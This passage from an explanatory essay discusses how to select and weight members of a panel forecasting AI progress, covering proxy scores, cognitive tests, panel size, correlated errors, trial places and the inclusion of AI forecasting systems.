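|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy, for comparison | 0.74 | 77% |
| Agreement with the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 | 70% |
| Agreement with the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 67% |
| Small updates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Confident first forecasts | 0.15 | 55% |
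| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

An advanced degree was no better than self-rated expertise at predicting accuracy. People who described themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate than others (a correlation of −0.13).

Agreement with the crowd is the best early sign of accuracy in the table. Researchers measure it with a proxy score, the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's. A crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so people who tend to forecast close to it independently are probably accurate too. In an earlier test that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, when two people were compared, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time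 Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, propose using these scores to judge forecasters before outcomes are known.

The signs overlap, so an organiser can't simply add them up. When Atanasov and Himmelstein put them all into a model without past accuracy, first-forecast proxy scores contributed the most, followed by confidence. Reasoning tests added almost nothing beyond the other signs. Even after half the questions had resolved, a person's proxy score on the remaining questions contributed about as much as their past accuracy.

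On AI questions, however, a proxy score can penalise more accurate forecasters. Proxy scores are reliable only if the crowd's errors aren't biased in one direction, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Suppose the crowd gives a 20% chance that an AI system will reach some milestone by December, Ruth gives 25% and Daniel gives 60%. Their proxy scores are 0.0025 and 0.16, so Ruth looks much better. If the system reaches the milestone, their Brier scores are 0.56 and 0.16, so Daniel's forecast was better.

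Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that proxy scores may miss accurate people with unusual views, but still expect them to be the most useful measures in a tournament about distant existential risks, where few questions resolve early. For AI timelines, it is safer to calculate proxy scores only on general questions, using a crowd of people with good records. Nobody appears to have tested this restriction.

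Cognitive tests avoid the problem because they don't depend on anyone's view of AI. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The correlation between two halves of the Good Judgment forecasters' own records is lower, at 0.74. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 75% may refer to accuracy after a correction for luck, or to a group with a wider range of skill. They therefore don't show that an hour of testing predicts accuracy better than a long record.

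In a newsletter post on the test, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Robert de Neufville writes that the abilities that matter are extending patterns, reasoning about probabilities and applying decision rules. He adds that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, proxy scores are also slightly better at identifying the worst. The test and proxy scores are therefore better for screening out weak candidates than for choosing among strong ones.

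Another approach is to ask candidates to predict other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, for instance, people earn more for correctly guessing the consensus of an accurate group. Atanasov and Himmelstein couldn't test this because Good Judgment participants hadn't made such predictions, so its value for choosing panel members is less certain.

People can also misunderstand these questions. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Its first report presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the experts' probability that progress would be rapid. These differ because someone could be 90% sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute revised the report after readers raised the problem, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

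### A few top forecasters or a larger panel

Once candidates have been scored, an organiser could appoint only the top few or keep many and give the better ones more weight. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that the skill of a crowd's members may affect its accuracy more than the method of collecting or combining forecasts. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compared small elite crowds in prediction markets and team polls, whereas earlier work on superforecasters had measured only their individual accuracy. This research favours being selective, but the elite crowds came from a large tournament where forecasters had long records, which a new AI panel won't have.

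A small panel also gives individual errors less chance to cancel out. If all members are equally accurate and any two members' errors correlate at 0.3, averaging five forecasts leaves 44% of one member's error variance, averaging 20 leaves 34%, and averaging 60 leaves 31%. A panel of the top five would therefore match a panel of the top 20 only if its members' individual error variances were about 24% lower. Going beyond 20 members adds little unless the new members think differently from the rest.

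Weighting by skill may not help much, given the small gains that *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports for 2018. For a new panel, a reasonable compromise is to remove clearly weak candidates, keep 20 or so and weight them only slightly by their shrunken scores. This approach fits the results from the US survey of economists, where the worst forecasters stood out much more clearly than the best. The organiser can weight more heavily by skill as more questions resolve.

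Choosing only the top few also changes how candidates forecast. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) points out that when only the highest-ranked forecasters win prizes, people try to beat the others rather than get the best expected score. Suppose 20 candidates compete for one place on the strength of one question, and all of them think the event has a 70% chance. If 19 report 70% and one reports 99%, the one who reports 99% has a 70% chance of winning the place, even though their expected Brier score is worse (0.29, compared with 0.21 for the others). Exaggerating like this becomes riskier over many questions, but choosing a single winner still rewards it.

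Admitting everyone who meets a fixed standard weakens the incentive to gamble, though people near the cut-off may still do so. Small payments tied to each person's score would help more, because they reward honest forecasts even from people who have no chance of finishing first.

### Avoiding a panel with one view of AI progress

Choosing forecasters for their general accuracy probably won't fill a panel with people who share a view of AI. The institute had earlier accuracy records, from 24 short-term questions, for 832 of LEAP's public participants. Murphy and colleagues compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 AI forecasts. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on half of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

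Selecting on a short AI record is much more likely to gather people with the same view. Suppose half the candidates expect fast progress, half expect slow progress, and the year turns out to be fast. If this puts the first group one point ahead in average relative accuracy, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 96% of the top quarter of candidates will come from that group. After a slow year, the same rule would pick almost entirely from the other group.

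Panellists who share a view tend to make similar errors. As an illustration, ten people from one group might each have an error variance of 0.8, with errors that correlate at 0.7. Their average forecast then has an error variance of 0.58, and adding ten more people like them lowers it only to 0.57. A panel of five people from each of two groups can be more accurate than this, even if its members are individually less accurate. If each member has an error variance of 1, and their errors correlate at 0.7 within a group but only 0.2 between groups, the average has an error variance of 0.48. With a higher correlation between the groups, this advantage would shrink or disappear.

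Recruiting from different professions may not be enough to get this benefit. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Disagreement between individuals accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. An organiser should therefore look at candidates' answers about AI rather than their job titles. The institute plans to search LEAP's data for "schools of thought", groups of people who give similar answers across many questions, and an organiser could do the same before choosing the panel.

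Once questions resolve, organizers can use contribution scores to identify who adds information. These scores compare the accuracy of the group's forecast with and without a given person. Suppose 19 people say 30% and one says 80%, for an average of 32.5%. If the event happens, the twentieth person improved the group's Brier score from 0.490 to 0.456. If it doesn't, that person made the forecast slightly worse. One unusual forecast is weak evidence of skill, so contribution scores also need many questions from periods with different rates of progress.

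Members of every group should meet the same general standard of accuracy, even if the organiser wants a varied panel. If the panel still splits into people who expect a milestone around 2029 and people who expect it around 2045, the organiser should publish both estimates as well as the average, because the average of 2037 could be a date that nobody on the panel considers likely.

### Trial places for improving forecasters

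Selecting panellists mainly on past accuracy will usually exclude improving forecasters like Daniel. The best argument for including some of them is that rejected candidates don't answer the panel's questions, so an organiser who always rejects improving forecasters will never find out whether that was a mistake.

A trial place can provide the missing data cheaply. At LEAP's rates, a one-year trial costs $1,000 to $2,000 in fees and produces 60 to 72 forecasts. If 30 of them resolve within the year, the candidate's average score would have a reliability of about 0.53 on independent political questions, and less on AI questions. Adding general questions with early deadlines would make the trial more informative. Someone also has to recruit and manage the trial members, but that is a small part of running a panel.

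Daniel's rising record makes it worth collecting more forecasts from him in a trial, but it doesn't justify giving him extra weight, because his slope, as in the earlier four-season example, is too noisy to count for much. A trial member's forecasts should therefore stay out of the published estimate until enough questions have resolved, and should then be held to the same standard as everyone else's. If Daniel has improved, his new scores will reflect it, so he needs no bonus for the slope.

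The organiser could learn more from the trial places by comparing the members who fill them. They could pair each improving candidate with a steady one whose recent accuracy is similar, then draw lots to decide which pairs get places. If the improving candidates did better on new questions, past improvement would have helped predict their accuracy beyond what recent accuracy alone could. Ten pairs would be far too few to detect a realistic difference, but several panels could pool their results. Even if this didn't settle whether improvement predicts later accuracy in general, each organiser would learn more about the people who took part.

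### AI systems as panel members

AI forecasting systems are also good candidates for trial places, because they can answer hundreds of questions at low cost. Metaculus already selects systems by their level of past accuracy in its benchmarking contests, then tests them on new questions. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), it compares systems on about 300 questions, then combines the best performers from earlier rounds and tests the combination against groups of about ten expert forecasters on roughly 100 questions.

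When a developer replaces the underlying model, the organiser should start a new record. The old version's accuracy is a reasonable first estimate of the new version's, and past gains between versions may justify a slightly higher estimate, since trends have predicted later accuracy better for successive AI systems than for people. To measure how much the new version has improved, the organiser could run both versions on every open question from the day of the change and compare their scores. Questions that have already resolved are a poor test, because the newer model may have seen the answers in training.

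Agents that use the same underlying model are likely to make similar errors. Giving each a full vote could let one model dominate the panel, so the organiser might average their forecasts and count the result as one member. Their scores on AI questions also need a separate check, because systems that are strong at general forecasting have underestimated AI progress too.

How much weight a panel should give AI systems alongside people is unsettled. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of relying on either alone, but the company is built around superforecasters and so has an interest in that answer. An organiser can test the claim by calculating the panel's forecast with and without the AI systems, scoring both, and repeating this whenever a system changes.
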